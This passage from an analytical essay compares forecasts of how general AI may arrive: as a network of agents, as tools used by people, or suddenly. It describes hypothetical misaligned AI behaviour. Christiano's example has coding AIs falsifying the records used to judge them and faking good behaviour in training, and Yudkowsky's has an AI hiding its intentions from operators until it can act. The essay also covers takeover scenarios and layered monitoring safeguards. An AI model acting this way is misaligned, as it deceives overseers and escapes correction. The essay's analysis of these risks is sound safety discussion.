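This comparison overstates the advantage of specialised models. Each small model has to learn ordinary language and basic reasoning again, so part of the extra capacity is duplicated. By the same formula, each needs a tenth as much text as the large model, so all 100 together need ten times as much, and a narrow field may not have enough. Drexler himself adds that people must choose the specialities, prepare the data and judge the results. The people with the expertise to do so are in hospitals and universities and rarely know how to train models, so AI companies found it easier to keep enlarging general ones. He expects AI assistants to remove much of this obstacle.

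Drexler's example of the new pattern, Biomni, is close to the drug request. Biomni is a Stanford system that uses a language model to direct 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Drexler argues that in such systems generality becomes a speciality of its own, and large models remain useful as coordinators. This model is more plausible than the one critics attributed to him in 2019, but it has a general learner at its centre. He also acknowledges a new risk, that a model specialised in coordination could direct enormous resources while having few abilities itself.

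In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which looks back over two years of essays, Drexler calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity". He compares large AI projects to a Moon programme, in which competing teams propose plans, decision-makers choose among them and units carry out bounded tasks on a budget. He thinks the "agentic" products now in use fit this description, because they organise work on assigned tasks and don't pursue goals of their own. Branwen was right that developers would let models act, but we can't infer from this alone whether the models' goals will stay bounded.

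Drexler has a poor record of predicting dates. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* recalls that in 1995 Drexler predicted uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system by 2026. In his recent essays, he avoids forecasts and discusses what people could do if AI became very capable, which makes the essays weaker evidence about which kind of AI will arrive first.

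### Patchwork AGI

Drexler mostly described services that people deliberately combine. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), considers what happens if nobody does this. It defines AGI as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform, and suggests that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that can together perform all these tasks although no single agent can.

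They illustrate the idea with a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, agent D runs code to find trends in the figures, and agent A writes the summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. The agents differ because their developers gave them different tools and different scaffolding, the software around a model that guides it through a task. Scaffolding that suits one field often makes an agent worse at others, so agents tend to specialise even when their underlying models are alike.

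It is unclear how much new ability the network in the example has. If A, C and D run on the same model, a developer could give A all the tools and drop the others. The group would then save money or time, but it couldn't do anything that a single agent couldn't. The case for a patchwork is stronger when agents hold private data, permissions or trained skills that others cannot simply copy.

Whether agents trade depends on transaction costs, which are the costs of finding another agent, explaining the task, paying and checking the result. Suppose an agent could do a task itself for $10 and a specialist would charge $4. If the transaction costs $7, the agent does better on its own, but if it costs $1, the agent saves $5 by delegating. Lower transaction costs make more trades worthwhile, and the number of possible trading pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45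 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500. As transaction costs fall, a sparse network in which most skills stay where they are becomes a dense one in which any agent can call on thousands of others.

Common standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, lower these costs. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents. They warn that if connecting agents becomes nearly free, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

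The network might become general gradually as agents accumulate skills, or suddenly if somebody introduces a coordinator that is much better at dividing and assigning tasks. The second possibility complicates the link between many weak systems and a slow takeoff. Christiano expected that before any powerful system arrived, a slightly worse version would already have changed the world, but a thousand agents that have each improved slowly could still gain a great deal from one new coordinator.

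People may belong to the network too. A group of agents could set the objectives and hire a person to inspect a building or give an expert opinion. The paper counts this as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, but acknowledges that the idea becomes trivial if people do too much of the work, since a company with human staff can already do what humans do.

### Safeguards for the network

A network of agents keeps changing, so it cannot be tested before release as a single model can. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose regulating how agents deal with one another, as governments regulate a market. Agents would trade inside a controlled environment with limited, monitored connections to the internet, banks and infrastructure. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on a high-stakes task, it would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent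 AI overseer found that it had behaved maliciously or negligently.

Some rules would charge agents for harming others. An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone, so it would pay a fee that rises the more its text resembles what is already there. Circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop trading if transactions suddenly multiplied or one group began to monopolise resources. Agents would also have to meet minimum standards, including resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to shut them down. Human overseers would look for tight clusters of agents that might be turning into a general intelligence. Outside the market, the proposals include legal liability, insurance, limits on monopoly and international coordination.

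They expect individual safeguards to fail, so they rely on several layers. If four layers each independently miss a tenth of dangerous events, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. If a shared weakness makes all four miss the same events, one in ten gets through. They therefore ask for layers whose failures are largely uncorrelated, but they also note that agents may be copies of one base model, which makes the agents easier to coordinate. AI overseers built on that same model may share the agents' blind spots.

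The proposal is an awkward fit for the danger that prompted it, because a patchwork that emerges spontaneously is made up of agents whose owners never agreed to common rules, while the controlled market needs somebody to build it and persuade owners to join. Safer agents may also be slower and more expensive than their rivals, and every useful connection to the outside world could also let harm out. The paper acknowledges both of these problems and suggests starting with small, controllable markets.

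### Intelligence as a society

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further than either proposal. They call the idea of one mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong", because they think intelligence has always come from interaction between different points of view. Human language let knowledge accumulate over generations. Later, writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, kept grain accounts without grasping their role in the economy. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, in combinations that change many times a day.

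They also find a society inside single models. Their earlier experiments studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, reasoning models that write out their working before they answer. Longer working did not by itself explain better results. The models produced something like a debate, in which different perspectives questioned and corrected one another. The researchers strengthened this pattern and concluded that it was a cause of the models' accuracy on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the pattern more common.

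This is evidence about how reasoning works, but it doesn't favour many systems over one. The debate inside DeepSeek-R1 takes place in a single model that one company trained, and a model that can generate its own debate may need other agents less. The historical argument has a similar gap, because human groups had to rely on language and institutions when nobody could enlarge a brain or copy an expert, whereas developers can enlarge and copy AI models.

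The paper's practical proposal is less open to this objection. Developers usually align a model by having people rate its answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and think it cannot work for billions of agents. They prefer to rely on roles and rules, like those that let a court function regardless of who the judge is. For instance, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring software for discrimination, while a court's AI checks the systems the government uses.

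### Arrival without a date

If general ability belongs to a network, AGI may not arrive on any particular day. For the bookkeeper who works from home, one agent might take over the sums this year and another the tax forms next year, while a person still handles awkward calls until a third agent can. Testing any one of these agents would show that it cannot replace the bookkeeper, even after the client has stopped paying one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking how difficult a task the best groups of agents can complete, and how quickly that changes, because there may be no threshold to detect. Forecasts of when a single system will pass a test could miss the change altogether.

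It is less certain that ownership of AGI would be divided. The agents that replace the bookkeeper might belong to three companies, none of which sells a general intelligence or could be ordered to switch one off. But Drexler held that automated AI development is compatible with either strong or weak centralisation, and that rapid progress could concentrate abilities in a few hands. One firm could own most of the services, or only the coordinator through which customers reach them. A firm that owned only the coordinator would still decide which services got work, even if each service had a different owner.

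## The view that the real contest is between AI and humans with AI

Ngo worried that a company would one day have no commercial reason to keep its chief executive. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman gave grounds for thinking it would still have a reason to. They accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build an AI system far superior to all present-day humans in many fields. But they think this system would have to compete with the humans of its own time, equipped with every other AI then available. A grandmaster at a tournament has to play unaided, whereas people defending a company or a country can use any tool they have, including AI. If they are right, the outcome depends heavily on how good people's tools already are when the system arrives.

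### Short-term and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman classify AI systems by whether their goals are short-term or long-term. A system has a goal, in their sense, if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of what it has done. A short-term goal leads to a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as software that meets a specification. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal, even though the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test its stability before anyone builds it. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over the next decade or taking over the world, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. AI systems with short-term goals can act as well as give advice, for example by driving a car or trading shares.

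They argue that people lose control only if two hypotheses are true. The first, which they grant, is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. The second, which they doubt, is that in several key fields only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. If AIs with short-term goals are nearly as useful, a country that uses only those will not be at a severe disadvantage.

As part of their case, Barak and Edelman said they expected developers to train powerful systems on short objectives, such as predicting the next word of a text, because longer tasks yield useful rewards less often. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and learns from a reward, which may come only at the end of a task. If each step has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a dead end, about 35 per cent of ten-step attempts reach the end, but only about one in 38,000 hundred-step attempts does. A chess program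 can also go back to an earlier position and try another move, whereas a company cannot go back and repeat a year with different decisions.

When they wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and simple settings, but that has changed. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe OpenAI's o3, which learned by reinforcement to search the web and use tools as it reasons. A task like comparing products online is still much shorter than running a company for ten years, so the difficulty may still apply over the time spans that matter most to the argument.

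Barak and Edelman add that engineers may be able to extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system. The designers of the chess program Stockfish borrowed ideas from AlphaZero, which had taught itself through reinforcement learning, and Stockfish later beat programs like AlphaZero. Checking an answer is also usually easier than finding it. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics even though discovering it took several scientific revolutions, so people may be able to follow reasoning they could never have produced.

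### Planning in a chaotic world

Barak and Edelman's main argument is that superior intelligence helps less as plans get longer. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple ones a few days ahead, but over longer periods their advantage shrinks until a rule of thumb does as well. Barak and Edelman call systems like the weather chaotic, loosely meaning that small differences at the start grow into large ones. If forecast errors double every two days, making the starting measurements a thousand times more precise gains about ten doublings, which keeps the forecast useful for only about 20 more days. They expect economies and political conflicts to behave similarly, partly because these involve many people who are hard to predict. Extra intelligence would then help most with plans of intermediate length, where the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless.

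This is a good argument about prediction, but a plan can be good without predicting much. A company that cannot foresee its market in ten years still benefits from more cash, better patents and more talented staff. Critics of the essay also pointed out that weather returns to an average, while wealth and technology have kept accumulating. Barak replied that simple rules capture such trends and that the rest is mostly noise. That may be true for someone forecasting the trend from outside, but it doesn't rule out a system accumulating resources faster than its rivals.

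### The two firms

Barak and Edelman imagine a competition between two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. Both have excellent engineering, so they differ in who leads them.

In the first firm, an AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to increase market share. The executive can follow the reasoning and later check whether market share rose. To do much better, the AI chief executive would need strategies that no human could understand, like a chess program's queen sacrifice that only makes sense after searching an enormous number of moves and replies. The board would have to follow the plan blindly for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would agree, and they think unpredictable events would ruin most such plans anyway. They cannot rule out an AI with superhuman intuition that it cannot explain,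 but they saw no evidence for one in the successes of deep learning.

The thought experiment compares only the quality of the two strategies. An AI chief executive with ordinary judgement could still deal with every division at once, at any hour, and would not need a week to read the engineers' work. These are the advantages of Bostrom's speed and collective superintelligence, and they don't depend on a brilliant plan. Barak and Edelman therefore give more reason to doubt that AI would outwit a human executive than to think the executive could keep up with it.

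They support their view of leadership with scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations, which an earlier study compiled for men in elite occupations. The scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2. A man who scores 7 is one standard deviation above average and ahead of roughly 84 per cent of men.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
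|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Heads of large firms would average about 113 on an IQ scale and doctors about 118, yet the heads earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers. They also think that firms paying such high salaries would already have hired cleverer executives if it helped.

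The data show that firms don't choose their leaders mainly by test score, but they are much weaker evidence that intelligence matters less over long horizons. Chief executives' average score rises with the size of the firm, and running a large firm is hardly a shorter-term job than running a small one. The heads of large firms also score almost as high as lawyers and judges, so much of the contrast comes from the doctors, whom medical schools select for academic ability. Most importantly, the figures compare groups of people who are about a third of a standard deviation apart, so they can't show what a mind far outside the human range could do with a company.

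### Ability, intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar comparison by a different route in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think that, like electricity or the internet, it may transform society but will take decades to do so, and that people can remain in control of it. They argue that biology is not what limits human ability. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate. AI is another tool, so better AI also makes its users more capable. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

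This view proves little if it is true only by definition. Someone with a chess engine can play as well as the engine by copying all its moves, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human partner in chess can hardly do better than that. Such a player is nominally in charge but adds nothing. Their view also requires that people keep adding something in most other fields. They argue that people will, because machines win at chess through speed, which few real tasks require. Where a task does require speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people keep control of the whole.

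Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts power with capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly. However capable a system is, its power depends on what people allow it to do. An AI that drafts perfect contracts can't buy a factory unless somebody gives it money and the authority to sign. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore focus on keeping capable systems from gaining power, whereas many alignment researchers try to make powerful systems safe. The distinction shows that no level of capability leads to loss of control by itself, but it leaves open whether companies will withhold power from AI when handing it over is profitable.

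Their most testable claim is that in some fields people already perform close to the best possible level, because the rest is chance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They discount persuasion tests in which participants risked at most a £20 bonus. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical, remarking that an intelligence advantage is little help in talking a dog out of a bone, but people routinely train dogs to give things up, using patience and rewards. The persuasion prediction is hard to test, because researchers cannot ethically talk people into doing themselves serious harm.

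### What changed by 2026

Narayanan (2026) kept most of this position in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning. He still expects organisations to take decades to adapt and still thinks many tasks have limits that people have almost reached. His example was forecasting the weather a year ahead, which chaos makes impossible to do precisely.

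The 2025 essay rejected fast takeoff and predicted that AI's role in AI research would grow gradually. In 2026 Narayanan qualified this, saying the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it". He thinks recursive self-improvement could bring large gains in things that are easy to measure, such as speed and efficiency, but that creativity would remain hard to test and therefore hard to train.

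He also described a "race" between AI-augmented humans and AI systems acting alone, and said he thinks people can ensure that they win it. He said this would take hard work, policy and politics, and conceded that it might become impossible in some distant future. In 2025 he and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not become meaningfully more capable than people with AI. By 2026 he was making the considerably weaker claim that people could secure that result if they worked for it.

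Narayanan dislikes thought experiments about companies run by AI. He argued that if AI owned companies and hired and fired people, the effects on human dignity and democracy would already be catastrophic, even if the AI were aligned. This is a reason to prohibit such companies, but it doesn't show that they would lose to companies run by people.

### Three objections

Barak and Edelman acknowledge that the long-term AI can use short-term AI too. Both sides then have the same help with engineering and analysis, and differ only in whether the strategist is a human or an AI. If longer plans bring diminishing returns, that difference should be small. But the tools may help the two sides unequally. A person has to explain to a tool what is wanted and check the result, while an AI with the same abilities built in may not need to. The long-term AI might also do without a long-term strategy and use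 its engineering skill in a quick plan, such as breaking into a large number of computers. Barak answered that hackers and defenders would both have AI, so neither side would necessarily gain a decisive advantage, and that hacking is a well-defined task. His answer is reasonable for software, where a program can confirm that an attack works, but it is much harder to specify what would make a laboratory safe from a biological attack.

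Branwen's objection that tools are slow because they wait for a person applies here too, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. They write that if a person has to approve every action, either the person becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. An executive who spends six minutes on each decision can review 80 in an eight-hour day. If the firm's AI engineers produce 8,000, the executive must leave 99 per cent of them unread or make the firm wait a hundred days. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can stay in control without approving everything, by auditing systems in advance, limiting each system's access, and using monitors that alert a human when something looks wrong.

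They expect the market to encourage this because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. For example, the cautious self-driving car company Waymo has done better than its more aggressive rival Cruise, which lost its licence. Narayanan reported in his keynote that his team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability, which includes consistency and recovery from failure, rose by only five or ten percentage points. In 2026, firms therefore still had a strong commercial reason to keep people involved. That reason weakens as AI becomes more reliable, and it was never strong where someone else pays for the mistakes.

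Finally, an AI trained only on short tasks may acquire long-term goals anyway. Barak and Edelman think this will not happen consistently unless the goals help with the training task. For example, a model that predicts the next word could raise its total score by writing "blah" over and over, since each repetition makes the next easier to predict. GPT-3, an early language model, didn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

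Christiano was not convinced, and described two ways long-term goals could arise. Suppose a firm trains AI systems to write code and rewards them for good results. Some learn to falsify the records the firm uses to judge them, and when the firm later discovers this, it trains them not to. If 95 systems in 100 care only about the current task and cheat whenever they can, while five have long-term goals and avoid anything the firm might eventually detect, this training favours the five. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40 per cent chance of a significant problem with such tampering. In the second case, a system with almost any long-term goal would behave well in training so that the training would not change its goal. He gave about a 25 per cent chance that this would soon become a serious problem and resist simple fixes.

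Edelman replied that firms would have good reason to act against a dishonest AI, as they do with a dishonest employee. He added that deception would refute the essay only if it were extremely consistent, because people need only some powerful systems without long-term goals. Christiano agreed that occasional deception would be much less dangerous, but said developers might not be able to tell which systems were deceptive. This is a serious problem for Barak and Edelman, because people can rely on short-term AI against long-term AI only if they know which is which.

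### AI against expert forecasters

Researchers have tested the forecasting prediction directly. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. An 80 per cent forecast for an event that then occurs scores 0.04, and a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25.

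*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported an AI system that matched superforecasters on this test in November 2025. The institute's more cautious *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from earlier in 2026, still put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 points, equivalent to about a year of AI progress, and projected parity for November 2026. By July, the institute could not statistically distinguish several systems' scores from those of superforecasters, it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

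Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams do better than individuals. AI systems might also be copying the market prices that the test shows them for some questions. One model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price.

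The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids relying on old human scores by having professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. The latest comparison, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Professionals significantly ahead? |
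|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Some forecasters have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that makes a forecasting bot.

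Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has survived so far, because the bots have drawn level with humans but not meaningfully outperformed them. It has no margin left, however. Scott Alexander, who generally disagrees with them, calls it a "great test case" in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). The bots should level off at about the standard of the best humans if people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, and keep improving if the limit is higher. Alexander expects a decisive answer within two years. Narayanan and Kapoor might keep their wider view even if the prediction fails, since they say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the core of that view is an account of how AI affects society and not any particular impact.

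There is some evidence of room for improvement. *AIA Forecaster* found that its system was less accurate than prices in busy prediction markets, but that combining the two was more accurate than the prices alone, so the prices left out something that could be known. This result also supports Barak and Edelman, because people set many of those prices, and their judgement combined with AI did better than either by itself. The room for improvement probably varies by subject. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep their results uncertain, so even a perfect forecaster might gain little there.

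These tests are weaker evidence about the two firms, because most of the questions are about the coming weeks or months, whereas a chief executive has to plan for years. An executive also needs to know what would happen if the firm took one course instead of another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts still thought it worse than top superforecasters in November. But Alexander judged AI to be at least as good as the best people on ordinary questions, and it is much cheaper. One forecast he bought took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged thousands of dollars. If the two were equally accurate, a firm would need some other reason to wait for the human team.

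## The view that general AI arrives suddenly into an unprepared world

Unlike Christiano, Drexler and those who back humans equipped with AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky does not expect people to live with capable AI for some time before anything far more capable appears. In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano both accepted that the most powerful system would have predecessors, but Yudkowsky argued that these might change the world very little. In the future he thought most likely, the world economy grows at about 5 per cent a year, never reaching 30 per cent, until an AI kills everyone within seconds.

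### Predecessors that change little

Yudkowsky offered several counterexamples to Christiano's premise that a slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much as a better one. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor had a pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction only an hour before they had one that could. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. Chimpanzees share at least 95 per cent of the human brain's design, but have not got even a tenth of the way to the Moon.

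In each case, a measure of the technology does not reliably predict its effect. An aeroplane with 95 per cent of the right parts may not fly. So even if developers improve their designs gradually, the effects may not grow gradually.

Christiano replied that his claim was about what an earlier system could do, and that he had no strong view about how much of the technology it would contain. If the dangerous system could improve itself explosively in a day, he argued, years earlier there would have been one that could do it in a month, and the explosion would have started then. He also thought large jumps happen mainly in fields that have had little investment. Go programs improved suddenly with AlphaGo because a large laboratory took over from individual programmers, and even that jump was worth only a few years of progress. By the time AI became dangerous, he expected the industry to have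 invested trillions of dollars and already found the easy improvements. He conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky answered that heavy spending on a field does not cover every idea in it. The Wright brothers accounted for a tiny part of spending on transport, and the first reactor for a tiny part of spending on military research. When AlphaGo appeared, companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's chips was building anything like it. Something similar could happen at the edge of a trillion-dollar AI industry. This argument is stronger than the list of inventions, because it shows how all of Christiano's investors could look hard for profits and still miss the one project that mattered.

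Yudkowsky allowed that AGI might instead come from work already attracting heavy investment, with many firms adding small improvements, as in chip-making, though he thought the outcome would be fatal either way. Events up to 2026 look more like this gradual path, since the main advances came from language models, on which the industry was already spending the most.

### Why weak AI might stay out of the economy

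Yudkowsky also doubted that regulators and large organisations would let weak AI change much. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day but needed years to get permission to sell it. If approval takes three years, an AI that designs the vaccine in an hour shortens the total time by less than a tenth of one per cent. Flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, because few of them involve language. He imagined a company whose technology could produce a true self-driving car but would end the world during the few years regulators took to approve the car.

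Christiano said people would still be allowed to improve many things, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computers. Some countries might refuse to build, but he found it hard to believe that all of them would. He also didn't think AI had to reach many firms. Google was then about 1 per cent of the American economy, and he imagined Google and its peers growing to 10 or 20 per cent.

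Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on a test when they discussed whether world output would grow by 10 per cent in one year. Christiano thought this very likely to happen before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought it would be difficult, and said that if AI had clearly caused it, he would take it as a sign that the future Christiano predicted was beginning. It had not happened by December 2026, but this is weak evidence for Yudkowsky, because Christiano had warned that the growth might come too late to be a useful test.

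Software is a partial exception to the argument about regulation. Yudkowsky himself named it as a relatively unregulated industry where AI income might jump. Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large increase in programming speed well before the end, which is roughly what happened. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recall that in 2025 AI agents began to complete software tasks that take hours, and ordinary programmers noticed. Since AI research consists largely of software, it could speed up a great deal, as Christiano expected, while hospitals and building sites carry on as before, as Yudkowsky expected.

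### Thresholds

Some abilities are useful only when they are nearly complete. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. They would catch it if it acted against them, so it would wait. An AI sure of hiding everything could act at once, and perhaps only two hours of progress would separate the two AIs. If so, people would learn little from years of experience with well-behaved AI, because the weaker systems would have had a reason to behave well.

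Christiano thought that such leaps ought to have precedents. He argued that if a system could suddenly become able to end the world, AI products earning $100 billion a year should also appear suddenly. Yudkowsky blamed regulation for the absence of such products. Sales figures can't reveal concealment, however, because nobody can count the times an AI considered acting and decided to wait.

Yudkowsky's other threshold came from nuclear physics. The multiplication factor of a reactor, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, so *n* generations multiply the number of neutrons by *kⁿ*. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons become about 45 if *k* is 0.999, and about 22 billion if *k* is 1.001. Yudkowsky accepted that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it, but thought the two stages might be a month or an hour apart if each improvement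 began to lead to slightly more than one further improvement.

The comparison shows that a tiny change can decide whether growth runs away, but it doesn't show how fast that growth would be. At a factor of 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations. A generation of neutrons lasts a fraction of a second, but if an AI needed a day for each round of improvement, doubling would take almost two years. Crossing the threshold is therefore not enough for a sudden explosion, which also requires very short rounds or a factor well above one.

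Christiano answered that if AI improves smoothly, it should overtake human researchers when it is making progress about as fast as they are, with a doubling time of around a year. He saw no reason to expect this to happen only once AI could double its abilities every ten seconds. His milestone was an AI that makes people and AI together twice as good at further AI research. Yudkowsky objected that nobody knows how to measure AI progress, and asked whether slow journal editors could keep the milestone from ever being reached. Christiano said he meant the overall output of the field, with all its real bottlenecks.

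Christiano suggested that after research speed first doubles, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three, and so on. These intervals add up to 12 months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …), so even this gradual version leaves people only about a year to adapt. In *AI #195* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, and that Christiano had gone on a podcast to warn about this.

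Christiano also said he would expect a sudden takeoff if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day started to, because the unused ability would take effect all at once. Developers who use each model to help build the next one are avoiding that particular danger.

### A different kind of AI

Yudkowsky left open what the prototype at the edge of the industry would be. Steven Byrnes (2025) describes one in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects language models to stall before superintelligence and a method closer to the brain's to reach it. He uses "AGI" to mean a system that could write a business plan, found a company and bring its revenue to $1 billion a year with no human help, which is a higher standard than replacing a bookkeeper.

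Byrnes takes the human brain as evidence that a better method exists. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less a single learning algorithm spread over about 100 million similar units. Its design has to fit into a small genome, and evolution changed it little after humans and chimpanzees split, yet people used it to invent farming, computers and rockets. People also use the same brain for every job. A person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better within hours, without an engineering project. Byrnes therefore expects most of the development work behind services like Drexler's to become unnecessary, because a general learner can pick up each new job by itself.

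He concedes that inventors rarely overlook a hugely profitable idea for years, but gives wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and none has led to more than a toy simulation.

Byrnes offers these figures as guesses:

| Question | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Research needed to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
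| Calendar time for the same step | 0 to 2 years |
| Hardware needed to train a human-level system | About one gaming graphics card |
| Computing needed, compared with GPT-4 | Less than a thousandth |
| Length of a training run on about ten data-centre chips | A couple of weeks |
| Arrival of the new method | Probably 5 to 25 years after 2025 |

Thirty person-years is ten researchers working for three years. By his account, the same advance takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress in language models.

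The figure is low partly because of where he starts counting. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks imitation limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games, and would look unimpressive for most of its development. Whatever finally brought it to human level should then take it further with little extra research. Existing AI also makes the new method easier to overlook, because few people will pay attention to it until it can do something language models cannot.

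Byrnes's argument for a sudden arrival does not depend on self-improvement. He uses Bostrom's formula, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving the system. In *AI 2027* the difficulty rises, but automated researchers increase the effort even faster. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low once somebody has the right method, so a small team could improve its system quickly with ordinary effort. Christiano's point about AI overtaking human researchers therefore does little to answer his argument.

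### Why existing AI would offer little preparation

On this view, language models make researchers more productive, as search engines and programming libraries do, but general AI does not develop from them. Byrnes expects it to appear in a world "not wildly different from today's", where people take better chatbots for granted as they do mobile phones. A team that needs so little hardware has no urgent need for customers or investors, and its engineers would rather improve the system than package it for sale. The company might not release the system publicly before superintelligence, and might hardly use it internally.

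People would then have little chance to learn from weak versions. Lessons from language models might not carry over, because the new systems would learn differently and, Byrnes thinks, be much more prone to deception. He doubts the new systems could help much with safety research, because by the time they were good enough to contribute, inventing superintelligence would be the easier task.

Christiano hoped that well-behaved AI would use up the opportunities a dangerous AI might exploit, such as unprotected computers and untapped sources of profit. Byrnes imagines mediocre AGIs spending five years spreading across the world's chips. He argues that a system equal to a million very fast copies of John von Neumann could still outbid or overpower all of them, because it would see opportunities they had missed. He thinks that dividing the rise in capability into three or five stages would not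 help, since at least one stage would still be enormous. This holds only if the stages are few and large, so his case again depends on progress being very fast.

### Whether a weaker version would come first

A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* replied with a version of Christiano's argument, that before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will train a less efficient version on a huge cluster, perhaps in combination with a language model. The reader expected such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year earlier. A simple core can also take a long time to develop. The essentials of modern language models would fit in a 30-page guide, but they took many years of research to work out.

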